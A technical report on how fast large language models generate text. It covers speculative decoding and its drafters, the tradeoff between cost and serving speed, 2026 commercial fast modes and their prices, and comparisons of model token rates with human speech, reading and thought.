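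### How many tokens a pass yields

Suppose the program accepts each drafted token with the same probability $a$, independently of the others. The $k$th token survives only if all those before it do, which has probability $a^k$. Together with the one token that every pass supplies anyway, the expected number per pass is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^g = \frac{1 - a^{g+1}}{1 - a}$$

If one step of the draft model takes a fraction $c$ of the time of a large pass, a round takes as long as $1 + gc$ large passes, and the speed-up is the number of tokens per round divided by $1 + gc$. With $a = 0.8$, $g = 5$ and $c = 0.1$, a round yields 3.7 tokens and takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, so tokens are generated about 2.5 times as fast.

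Drafting more tokens soon stops helping. For the same $a$ and $c$:

| Tokens drafted | Chance that the last one survives | Tokens per pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 33% | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 26% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 11% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1% | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Even an infinitely long draft that took no time to produce would yield an average of only $1/(1-a)$ tokens per pass, where $a$ is the acceptance rate. That is 5 tokens at 80% acceptance and 10 at 90%.

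A better draft model doesn't always give a larger speed-up. Leviathan and colleagues accelerated an 11-billion-weight translation model on a single chip. With a draft model of 77 million weights, the acceptance rate was 75% and translation ran 3.4 times as fast. A draft model ten times larger raised acceptance to 82%, but the speed-up fell to 1.7 times because drafting took longer.

### Large batches and many experts

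The method relies on spare arithmetic capacity, which shrinks as batches grow. If each stream checks six tokens per pass, 50 streams reach the H100's critical batch size of about 300. Beyond that, every rejected token uses arithmetic that could have served another stream. In the example above, the large model does the arithmetic for six tokens to get 3.7, which is 1.6 times as much per output token as without drafting.

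Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, measured this on Qwen3-8B with a mixture of prompts from ten benchmarks. When the model checked 8 tokens per request, their own drafting method made decoding 2.67 times as fast for a single request, but only 1.49 times as fast with 64 requests at once. When the model checked 16 tokens per request at that load, most of the methods they tested were between 2% slower and 10% faster than ordinary decoding.

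Mixture-of-experts models have a problem even with a single stream, because the drafted tokens may need different experts. By Erdil's formula for independent tokens, six tokens of Kimi K3 use 10% of the experts, compared with 2% for one token, and the chips have to read 168 gigabytes, up from 52. If reading were all that mattered, 3.7 tokens per pass would make the stream only 14% faster. (Neighbouring tokens in a text may well pick more of the same experts than the formula assumes, which would help.)

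The method helps more when exchanges between chips take up most of the time, because six tokens can share each exchange. On 64 Rubin GPUs, Kimi K3 would need 0.14 milliseconds to read those 168 gigabytes and at least 0.26 milliseconds for the exchanges, if sending six vectors takes no longer than sending one. At 3.7 tokens per pass, the limit would be about 9,300 tokens per second, compared with 3,300 at one token per pass. If each of the five drafting steps took a tenth as long as an ordinary pass, the limit would fall to about 6,700.

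### Drafts from the large model's own vectors

A separate draft model has to predict the large model's next tokens from the text alone. But the large model's internal vectors already contain a lot of information about the tokens after the next one. EAGLE-3, a widely used drafter from 2025, takes these vectors as input and needs only one layer. It still has to run once for every drafted token.

Developers also build drafters into the model itself. In multi-token prediction, a small additional module learns during training to predict tokens further ahead. DeepSeek trained such a module together with DeepSeek V3. Zhou and colleagues list Qwen3.8 and a preview of Tencent's Hy4 among the 2026 models that include one. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro has one with three layers, and vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* reports that the module roughly triples output speed.

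The drafter can also be trained later. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek now adds it after the main training, with the large model's weights fixed. The drafter has three layers, drafts five tokens in a single pass and attends to only the last 128 tokens.

### Diffusion models, alone and as drafters

The idea of drafting a whole block in one pass comes from diffusion language models, which start with a block of blanks and fill it in over several passes, many tokens at a time. In principle, a diffusion model doesn't need a draft. If it fills 32 blanks in 8 passes, it writes an average of 4 tokens per pass, about as many as speculative decoding does.

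So far this has lowered quality, because the model picks each token in a pass independently of the others in that pass. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the example of a reply that could begin "of course" or "no problem". A model that picks both words at the same time may well write "of problem". Using more passes avoids many such mistakes but reduces the speedup, which disappears at 32 passes for 32 tokens.

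Chen, Liang and Liu (2026) report in *DFlash* that open diffusion models typically write worse text than ordinary models and often need many passes. In 2025, LLaDA became the first such model with billions of weights, and it performed about as well as Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights. It had to fix the length of its text in advance and couldn't use a KV cache efficiently. Newer versions solve both problems by writing one block after another, but they generally still perform worse than the best ordinary models.

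Chen and colleagues therefore use diffusion only for the draft, where a mistake slows generation but never reaches the final text. Their drafter, DFlash, has five layers and takes the large model's internal vectors as input. It fills up to 16 positions in one pass, in less time than EAGLE-3 needs to draft 8 tokens one by one. On maths problems, DFlash made Qwen3-8B 5.1 times as fast when generating a single stream, and 2.8 times as fast per stream when generating 32 at once. A similar drafter without the large model's vectors made generation only two to three times as fast.

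A draft containing "of problem" is still a problem, because the large model rejects everything from the second word on. In chat, the chance that the large model accepts DFlash's next token, given that it has accepted all the earlier ones, falls from 72% at the first position to 63% at the last. For EAGLE-3, the chance rises from 53% to 74%, because it drafts each token based on the ones before it. DSpark, by Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek, combines the two approaches. It drafts the block in parallel, then a very small module works from left to right, adjusting each token's probabilities based on the token before it. Once the module has picked "of", "course" becomes more likely and "problem" less likely.

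They trained all three drafters on the same data and had each draft seven tokens at a time for Qwen3-4B. These are the average numbers of tokens per pass, including the one that the large model adds:

| Drafter | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| DFlash | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| DSpark | 5.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

DSpark also estimates how likely the large model is to accept each drafted token. A scheduler weighs these estimates against the current load and sends only the promising tokens to the large model, so a busy system checks shorter drafts. In DeepSeek's live service, users of V4-Pro got their text 57 to 78% faster than with the older one-token-ahead module, at the same total throughput.

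Comparisons based on developers' own published numbers exaggerate the differences between drafters. On a set of school maths problems, the published speed-ups of four drafters differed by up to 4.6 times ordinary speed. When Zhou and colleagues trained all four on the same data and ran them on the same software, the gap shrank to 1.5 times ordinary speed.

### A thousand tokens per second on eight GPUs

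In June 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi offered a two-week trial of a version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro that ran about ten times as fast as the normal service. The model is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.02 trillion weights, 42 billion of them active. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports more than 1,000 tokens per second, with a peak of about 1,200 in a demonstration. The model ran on a single server with eight ordinary GPUs, whose type Xiaomi doesn't name.

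The speed came from three changes:

- Xiaomi stored the experts' weights at 4 bits and left everything else at its original precision. Converting the whole model to 4 bits had damaged its reasoning and coding. With only the experts converted, and further training to get the model used to the lower precision, it scored about as well as before on Xiaomi's benchmarks.
- DFlash drafted blocks of 8 tokens. Xiaomi restricted the drafter to a short window of recent text, so its cost doesn't grow with the context.
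- TileRT, the megakernel software that also speeds up GLM-5, kept the whole calculation running on the GPUs without a break.

Only the second change gets more tokens out of a pass. Each pass yielded an average of 6.3 tokens in coding, 5.6 in maths and 4.3 in agent tasks. Xiaomi gives no number for general conversation but says acceptance there is "not yet high".

If the peak of 1,200 tokens per second came from coding, the model completed about 190 rounds per second, each taking 5.3 milliseconds including drafting. At that many rounds per second, it would generate about 1,060 tokens per second in maths and 820 in agent tasks. Without drafting, it would perhaps generate 200 to 300 tokens per second.

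There seems to be room for improvement. By Erdil's formula, 8 tokens would use about 16% of this model's experts, so each pass would read roughly 100 gigabytes, assuming 8 bits for each parameter outside the experts. Eight B200s could read that in 1.5 milliseconds, so most of the 5.3 milliseconds must go to something other than reading weights, unless Xiaomi used much slower GPUs.

### Acceptance rates on reasoning traces

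Most of these tests had the model answer directly, without a long chain of reasoning. Chen and colleagues also tested DFlash on Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. On maths competition problems and graduate-level science questions, they got 4.6 to 5.8 tokens per pass, which made generation 3.6 to 4.6 times as fast, a somewhat smaller gain than with direct answers.

Drafters can become less effective as the output gets longer. In *Test-Time Speculation*, Kumar, Sanghavi and Das (2026) found that EAGLE-3 drops to 1.1 tokens per pass after about 20,000 tokens of output, so it no longer helps. With DFlash and a 35-billion-weight model, the number fell from 15 to 1.7 on competition maths. The large model's text became more predictable over the same stretch, so harder reasoning doesn't explain the decline. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to the drafters' training texts, which are typically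 shorter than 2,000 tokens.

Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, provides good evidence for that explanation. Meng used ordinary small language models, which don't have this training gap, as drafters for a 7-billion-weight reasoning model working on 500 maths problems. Acceptance didn't fall anywhere in the first 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, and it was slightly higher in the second half of a chain than in the first.

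Developers can repair this decline with more training. Kumar and colleagues keep training the drafter while it runs, using the checks the large model already makes as training data, and get 41% more tokens per pass on average. In Chen and colleagues' tests of DFlash, a little additional training on long texts was enough. It raised the yield on one question-answering task from 3.6 to 6.0 tokens per pass at a context of 16,000 tokens.

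A model can also draft for itself. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Reasoning Model Inference with Sparse Self-Speculative Decoding* (2025), the large model drafts 8 tokens while reading only about 5% of its KV cache, then checks them with the full cache. On reasoning tasks it accepts an average of 6.2 of the 8, compared with fewer than 2 from EAGLE-3. But drafting each token still requires reading all the usual weights, so the method helps only when the caches make up most of the data read, as they do with many long streams, and it would do little for one short chain of thought.

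High acceptance doesn't guarantee fast generation. *TraceSpec* (2026) tested web-browsing agents running Qwen3-8B. As the context grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 32,000, each round produced more tokens (5.5, up from 3.6), but speed fell from 83 to 23 tokens per second because each round apparently took more than five times as long.

### What the draft can't guess

Meng also sorted the drafted tokens by type. With a drafter from the same family as the large model, acceptance was at least 93% for numbers and mathematical operators, but 79% for words such as "wait", "however" and "check", which a reasoning model uses when it reconsiders. With an unrelated drafter, acceptance for these words was 44%. Meng tried three kinds of additional training to improve the drafts, including one aimed at these words and one at uncertain positions generally, but none raised the number of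 tokens per pass.

When the model always chose its most probable token, it got stuck on 46 of the 500 problems in Meng's data, rechecking its own work until it ran out of tokens. These chains were the most predictable text in the data, with acceptance close to 99%, and all of them ended in a wrong answer.

It's hard to tell from a task's subject how predictable it is. Zhou and colleagues measured how uncertain the large model was about its next token on ten benchmarks, and it was most certain on one programming test and least certain on another. The DSpark type of drafter got 6.4 tokens per pass on the five most predictable benchmarks and 3.6 on the other five. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (Abdellatif, 2026) found only a weak link between uncertainty and acceptance, and the highest acceptance in chat. But that study used only 200 prompts, and both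 DeepSeek and Xiaomi find that chat does worse than maths and code.

In a proof, the key step can be very short, such as deciding to try induction or substitute a particular expression. If the draft predicts it wrong, the large model rejects the guess and supplies its own token, and later tokens must wait for the next pass. Generation is then no faster than it would be without a draft, and slightly slower when drafting time is included. A long routine calculation before or after that step may still run at five or six tokens per pass.

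Meng's same-family drafter had an average acceptance rate of about 92% and got 5 tokens per pass out of a possible 6. At that rate, the formula gives no more than 13 tokens per pass, however long the drafts are. Getting 100 tokens per pass would require an acceptance rate of 99%, and the small model would then write about 99 of every 100 tokens in the chain of reasoning.

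## What speed costs, and how fast the leading models run in 2026

Kimi K3's listed speed of 33 tokens per second is about a hundredth of what 64 Rubin GPUs could deliver at one token per pass. Most of that gap is due to price. A provider can speed up each stream by running fewer streams on the same hardware, but then fewer customers have to cover the hardware's full cost.

### The curve of cost against speed

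Suppose a provider rents $N$ chips at $r$ dollars per second each, and the chips complete one decode step for $b$ streams in $t$ seconds. At one token per pass, each stream gets $1/t$ tokens per second, and

$$\text{cost per token} = \frac{N\,r\,t}{b}$$

On one H100, the 70-billion-weight model generates 47 tokens per second for a single stream, which costs about 12 dollars per million tokens at Erdil's assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour. With 300 streams, the simple formula gives the same speed per stream at 4 cents per million tokens. The formula therefore implies no tradeoff between speed and price, but it is incomplete.

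The choice arises because KV caches, additional experts and network traffic make $t$ grow long before the critical batch size.

Erdil shows how much difference the traffic makes by first leaving it out. At the number of GPUs that gives the highest speed, the chips then spend about two thirds of the time on hops, so each token costs only about three times the minimum. Real costs vary over a much wider range, which Erdil attributes entirely to limited network bandwidth. (KV caches and experts, which the simple formula also ignores, must play a part too.)

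Each stream sends its own vectors, and Erdil's figure of 16 microseconds per all-reduce for 100 streams comes to 0.16 microseconds per stream. Above roughly 70 streams, this traffic takes longer than the fixed overheads of about 11 microseconds. At 300 streams it would take 48 microseconds, or 15 milliseconds per token for a model with 320 all-reduces, which alone would limit each stream to 65 tokens per second. These numbers assume NVIDIA's lowest-latency protocol, which uses only part of the links' bandwidth, but they show why the best batch for a fast service is well below 300.

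### Thirty times the output for 7% less speed

Near the maximum speed, a small slowdown can greatly increase output per watt. Davies and colleagues calculate that slowing each stream from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raises output per watt nearly 30-fold for Llama 3 70B on 128 chips with HBM3, at a context of 4,000 tokens.

The numbers are consistent with an increase from one stream to 32. Each additional stream adds a 0.67-gigabyte KV cache, and reading 31 more caches adds 0.037 milliseconds to a 0.486-millisecond step. In the LIMINAL model, the rest of the step takes as long for 32 streams as for one.

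The table shows how the curve continues, with the numbers of streams worked out from the speeds:

| Context | Streams | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 2,059 | 2,059 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 1,913 | 61,000 |
| 4,000 | about 20,000 | 42 | 822,000 |
| 128,000 | 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 128,000 | about 600 | 42 | 26,000 |

With short texts, the slowest setting produces 400 times as much total output as a single stream. With texts of 128,000 tokens, slowing each stream by a factor of 45 raises total output only 14-fold, because most of the data read from memory is KV cache.

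The tradeoff is somewhat worse in practice because LIMINAL leaves out the time it takes to send data. Over links as fast as an H100's, sending the vectors of 32 streams would add about 2.3 microseconds to each of the 240 exchanges. Each stream would then get about 930 tokens per second, and total output would rise 14-fold.

The slow end runs at 42 tokens per second because the memory is full there and each step reads all of it, which takes 24 milliseconds for 96 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. Solmaz (2026), in *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*, reports that Pope uses the same ratio of memory size to bandwidth as a rule for ordinary services. Under this rule, a provider should read the whole memory once per step, which has meant steps of around 20 milliseconds over many generations of HBM. Longer steps gain nothing, because the chips would only read the same data twice. Pope compares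 the system to a train that departs every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full.

Pope also estimates that a token can cost up to a thousand times as much in a single stream as in a full batch, assuming the chips read all the weights for the single stream. If they read only the experts in use, Kimi K3 requires reading 52 gigabytes per token for one stream and 0.18 gigabytes per token at its critical batch size of about 8,000, so the single stream costs closer to 300 times as much.

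A "slow mode", by contrast, wouldn't save much, because each stream still needs its own arithmetic and KV cache reads, and larger batches don't reduce either.

### How much customers pay for speed

Where on the curve a provider should operate depends on how much customers value speed. Erdil assumes that a token's value to a customer grows with the serial speed raised to a power $\alpha$, so that customers choose the service with the highest

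$$\frac{(\text{tokens per second})^{\alpha}}{\text{price per token}}$$

Erdil found that $\alpha \approx 3$ made the full model fit the speeds and prices that Artificial Analysis recorded in 2024. At that value, a customer would pay eight times as much per token for twice the speed. The resulting setups, for which Erdil's table uses an $\alpha$ of 4, look like this on H100s with speculative decoding:

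| Model | Tokens per second | Share of maximum speed | Cost per million tokens | H100s | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | 64% | $0.54 | 23 | 197 |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 57% | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 50% | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 58% | $4.53 | 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 116 | 54% | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

All five batches are below the H100's critical size of about 300, and those for the mixture-of-experts models are far below their critical size, which is larger. Even so, customers who care this much about speed get only half to two thirds of the maximum.

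Speculative decoding lets a model generate tokens faster at any given cost per token. With 16-bit weights, Erdil gets 69 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B without it and 95 with it, both at about 51 cents per million tokens.

An $\alpha$ of 3 probably overstates what most customers would pay. It is based on one year's prices for open models and assumes that all customers are alike. Anthropic's current prices suggest a much lower $\alpha$ for a lot of work.

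### The cost of latency targets

Providers also give up output to keep human users from waiting. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-less LLM Serving*, call this loss the "human tax". Typical targets for chat are a first token within half a second to two seconds and then 10 to 20 tokens per second. To meet them, the software splits each long new prompt into chunks and runs decode steps for other users between chunks, so their text doesn't stall. Smaller chunks make the chips reread the weights more often.

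They measured the loss on Qwen 2.5 32B, running on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. The load imitated software agents, with 1,000 sessions of ten requests each and no pauses between requests. With the smallest chunks, total output fell by 15% at a context of 8,000 tokens, by 40% at 32,000 and by 60% at 64,000. (The paper's headline range of 60 to 93% comes largely from other studies.)

Those settings are extreme. With chunk sizes that real services use, output at 64,000 tokens fell from 5,130 to 4,260 tokens per second, a loss of 17%. Lian and colleagues report 20.4% because they divide the drop by the lower number. When traffic included human pauses between requests, the loss was about 2% because the hardware had spare capacity.

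A loss of 17% fits Pope's expectation that a slow mode would save little. Lian and colleagues argue that agents don't need these targets, since no person watches their text appear. That makes sense for someone running hundreds of agents who wants the most work per GPU. But by their own formula, the time for a long answer is almost entirely the number of tokens times the time per token, so someone waiting for one agent to finish a long task still benefits from faster output.

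### What companies sell

Several companies now sell the same model at two speeds. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that makes a model up to 2.5 times as fast without changing its answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists standard prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and twice those prices for fast mode.

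When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it cost six times the standard rate for the same speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By Opus 4.8, fast mode cost only twice the standard rate, since Artificial Analysis (2026) lists a standard price for Fable 5 that is double Opus 4.8's standard price and equal to Opus 4.8's current fast price.

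OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast runs on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens per second, 11 times that of Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Those ratios imply about 68 and 150 tokens per second for the two Claude models. OpenAI opened the service to a small group of customers in August 2026.

The table lists these services together with two very fast ones from earlier sections:

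| Model | Standard speed | Fast speed | Price multiple | Hardware for fast speed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | up to 2.5 times standard | 6 | not named | early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | about 150 | 2 | not named | mid-2026 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | about 100 | over 1,000 | – | 8 GPUs | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | about 130 | – | not named | mid-2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | up to 750 | not stated | Cerebras wafers | August 2026 |
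| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55–69 (Fable 5.1) | up to 2.5 times standard | 2 | not named | November 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B | – | 3,431 | – | Groq 3 LPX | 2026 |

The standard speed of Opus 5 comes from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. For Fable 5.2, the table uses its predecessor's speed, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The range covers five levels of "effort", a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.

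A stream in Anthropic's fast mode costs up to five times as much per hour, because it writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price per token. An hour of continuous output from Fable 5.2 costs about 9 dollars at the standard 60 tokens per second and about 43 dollars at 150 tokens per second in fast mode. If the hardware and profit margin are the same in both modes, Anthropic can afford to run a fifth as many streams per chip in fast mode. Fast mode originally cost six times the standard rate per token, which corresponds to a fifteenth as many streams. Newer chips, better drafting or a thinner margin could each explain the price drop.

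These prices also test Erdil's $\alpha$. If it were 3, a token at 2.5 times the speed would be worth almost 16 times as much, and every customer would pay double for it. For customers who are better off with the standard mode, $\alpha$ must be below

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.76$$

Anthropic itself recommends the standard mode for long autonomous tasks, automated jobs and anything where cost matters, and fast mode for work such as live debugging, where a person is waiting. There probably isn't one value of $\alpha$ for the whole market. (Fast mode also has separate usage limits, so not everyone who wants it can use it all the time.)

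The two speed modes keep separate caches, so a user who turns on fast mode halfway through a conversation pays the full fast-mode price for the model to reread the conversation so far.

### How the sold speeds compare with the ceilings

Standard services run far below what the hardware allows, even when the limit is calculated for only eight chips. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured over 280 tokens per second for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and described this as about 70% faster than models such as gpt-oss-120B, which implies around 165 for gpt-oss-120B. Sankaralingam's eight-chip limit for that model is 3,200 tokens per second.

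Pope's rule predicts the standard speeds much better than any of the ceilings do. Steps of 15 to 20 milliseconds give 50 to 67 tokens per second at one token per pass, and the most capable models mostly run at 45 to 70. The match may be partly accidental, because if these services use speculative decoding and get two or three tokens per pass, their steps must take 30 milliseconds or more. Anthropic sells the same model at 2.5 times the standard speed, which shows that the standard speed is a commercial choice.

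The fastest services get much closer to the limits. The ceiling for Llama 3 405B on wafers like Cerebras's was about 3,100 tokens per second, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 is plausible even if the model is very large. OpenAI doesn't disclose its size. Xiaomi reached 1,000 tokens per second on ordinary GPUs, but with about five tokens per pass.

Memory bandwidth barely limits the speed of Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX. The rack's 256 chips can together read 31 billion 8-bit weights in less than a microsecond, but the measured speed corresponds to 290 microseconds per token. Communication between chips and calculations that have to run in order must take up nearly all of that time.

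### Larger models are usually slower

A company's bigger, more expensive models tend to generate text more slowly than its smaller, cheaper ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash is more than twice as fast as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists at 109 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 vs. Gemma 4 E4B* lists Sonnet 5 at 84 tokens per second, while the more expensive Opus 5 runs at 53. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Claude Fable 5 "feels big" in both speed and cost.

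Open models allow a better comparison because their sizes are public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion per token and runs at 78 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Kimi K3 uses about twice as many weights per token and runs at less than half the speed.

There are plenty of exceptions, though. Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough for a phone, ran at only 47 tokens per second in the same comparison where Sonnet 5 reached 84. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs more than Opus 5 but isn't slower. The number of streams a provider runs on each chip can affect speed more than the size of the model does.

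The same model's speed also varies between measurements. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second soon after its release in September 2026, and at 71 at other times. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a later speed of 45 to 49, depending on the effort level. A difference of 10 or 20 tokens per second between two models may therefore reflect demand that week more than their design.

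Effort has far more influence on how long a task takes. GPT-6 Astra needed 3.1 minutes per task at its lowest effort and 19.2 at its highest, because it wrote about five times as many tokens at nearly the same speed. Artificial Analysis' *Google* lists even longer times for Google's best models, with 23.6 minutes per task for Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort and 32.8 for Gemini 4 Carbon. On Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI*, the three models that finish fastest are GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all at low effort, with 0.6 to 1.7 minutes per task. The current top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, isn't among them.

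### Little change in standard speed

The next table lists standard speeds for models that were at or near the top when they came out:

| Release | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 61 (calculated) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 109 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 68 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 53 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 55–69 |
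| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 45–71 |

The GPT-5.2 figure, from Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)*, is for the version that answers without reasoning first. The GPT-4 figure is Erdil's estimate of the model's speed when served efficiently on H100s. OpenAI probably ran GPT-4 on older chips at first, so its real speed in 2023 was likely lower. Speeds may have risen between 2023 and 2025, but the measurements in the table, which begin in December 2025, show no sign of a rise since then.

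Faster chips haven't sped models up much because providers use most of the gain for other things. Erdil calculates that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by only about 25% per generation from the V100 to the A100 and from the A100 to the H100. Growth in model size has offset some of that increase.

Pope's rule suggests another reason. If providers fill the memory and read all of it in each step, the step time depends on the ratio of memory size to bandwidth, and chip makers have been increasing both. An H100 can read all its memory in 24 milliseconds, a B200 in about 22 and a Rubin GPU in 15. Rubin has almost six times the bandwidth of the H100 but would make such a service only 60% faster.

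The fast tiers have changed far more. In August 2026, some customers could use a model close to the best available at up to 750 tokens per second, more than ten times the usual speed. Three weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that ran at around 50 tokens per second. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. If its standard speed is close to Fable 5.1's, its fast mode delivers at most 140 to 170 tokens per second.

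## How tokens per second compare with human thinking

At 50 tokens per second, roughly the standard speed of the best models, a model writes about 15 times as fast as a person talks, 9 times as fast as a person reads, and more than a thousand times as fast as a writer finishes text. The ratio depends more on which human activity is used for comparison than on whether the model runs on a standard service or the fastest one on sale.

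### Speech, typing, reading and inner speech

*No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) gives 140 to 180 words per minute as the typical rate of speech. The study's 94 Dutch speakers averaged 176 to 180 words per minute when talking about their lives, 160 when reading aloud and 252 when reading silently, compared with a usual silent reading average of about 240. At three quarters of a word per token, speech at 150 words per minute comes to 3.3 tokens per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses a rate of about 120 words per minute for an advanced typist.

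Inner speech is harder to time. In *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people counted aloud and silently. Those who counted fast aloud also counted fast in their heads, and people got further when counting silently in only one of three experiments. So thinking in full words seems to be about as fast as talking. But a lot of inner speech is much more condensed. *The Role of Motor Inhibition During Covert Speech Production* describes a range from thinking without words to thinking in words. Korba estimated that people experience inner speech, in fragments, at about 380 words per minute, and that the same thoughts spelled out in full sentences would come to about 4,200 words per minute.

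Reading rates vary almost as widely. In *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing “Speed Limits” on Reading Rate*, Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016) showed people words one after another, which limits the need for eye movements. People reached nearly 1,200 words per minute when the test isolated word recognition. The rate fell to 800 when there were more words than short-term memory can hold.

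The table compares these rates with three model speeds. The fastest OpenAI service runs at up to 750 tokens per second, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, runs at 3,400. The last two rows assume that in an eight-hour day a writer finishes 1,000 words and a programmer finishes 100 lines of ten tokens each.

| Human yardstick | Tokens per second | 50 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 3,400 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
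| Speech (150 words/min) | 3.3 | 15× | 225× | 1,020× |
| Fast typing (120) | 2.7 | 19× | 280× | 1,275× |
| Silent reading (240) | 5.3 | 9× | 140× | 640× |
| Inner speech, fragments (380) | 8.4 | 6× | 89× | 400× |
| Recognizing single words (1,200) | 27 | 1.9× | 28× | 128× |
| Inner speech, spelled out (4,200) | 93 | 0.5× | 8× | 36× |
| Writer's daily output | 0.046 | 1,080× | 16,200× | 73,000× |
| Programmer's daily output | 0.035 | 1,440× | 21,600× | 98,000× |

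The comparison is least fair in the last two rows. A writer spends most of the day reading, planning and deleting, but only the finished text counts here, while a model's speed includes every token of its reasoning. If a model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it produces the 1,000 words, it takes 17 minutes at 50 tokens per second. That makes it 28 times as fast as the writer, rather than 1,080 times.

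The row for silent reading has the opposite problem, because it compares human reading with a model's writing. Models read during prefill, which is much faster than writing. The 128,000-token prompt that Llama 3 405B processed in 3.8 seconds would take a person 6.7 hours at 240 words per minute. On this task the model was about 6,300 times as fast, although it needed 16 servers.

### Ten bits per second

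Zheng and Meister propose a yardstick that also works for behaviour without words. They ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, leaving out variations that don't matter for the task, and express the answer in bits. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A typist who writes two words of five characters per second therefore produces

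$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

Other activities have similar rates. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, or 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second. The rates in their table range from about 5 bits per second for choosing between responses in the laboratory to 30–50 for recognizing objects.

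The measured information rate of speech depends on what is counted. The table gives 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gets only 13 for conversational English, by having a language model predict each word and measuring how surprising the actual word is. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) explains that the higher figure describes speech at the level of sounds and the lower one at the level of words. The lower figure suits comparisons with language models better, because they also work by predicting text.

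At one bit per character, a token of four characters carries 4 bits. A model at 50 tokens per second produces 200 bits per second, 20 times the human rate, and one at 750 produces 300 times the human rate. This comparison isn't independent evidence, because the human and model rates both depend on the same assumption about English, and the result nearly repeats the row for typing. It probably also overstates the models' rate. In Meng's tests of speculative decoding, a small model's guesses passed the check about 92% of the time, so a large part of a chain of reasoning is very predictable. If each token carried one bit, 50 tokens per second would be only 5 times the human rate.

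The figure of 10 bits per second also leaves out most of what happens in the brain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as task-relevant information, meaning the distinctions that a person forms and turns into an outcome. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. Each bit of output could therefore involve an enormous amount of processing.

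### Whether a token is a unit of thought

These ratios all assume that a token of model output is worth about as much as a token of human speech or thought. Erdil disputes this in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was NVIDIA's latest GPU. A developer can always make a model faster by giving it fewer layers and accepting worse text, and GPT-3.5 was faster per token than the better GPT-4. Comparing speeds by token count therefore favors models that do less work on each token.

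This objection holds fairly well for models of the same generation. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash writes more than twice as fast as the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro. It holds less well over time, because the best models have become much more capable since December 2025 while their standard speed has hardly changed. So the amount of thought per token can differ even between two models that run at the same speed.

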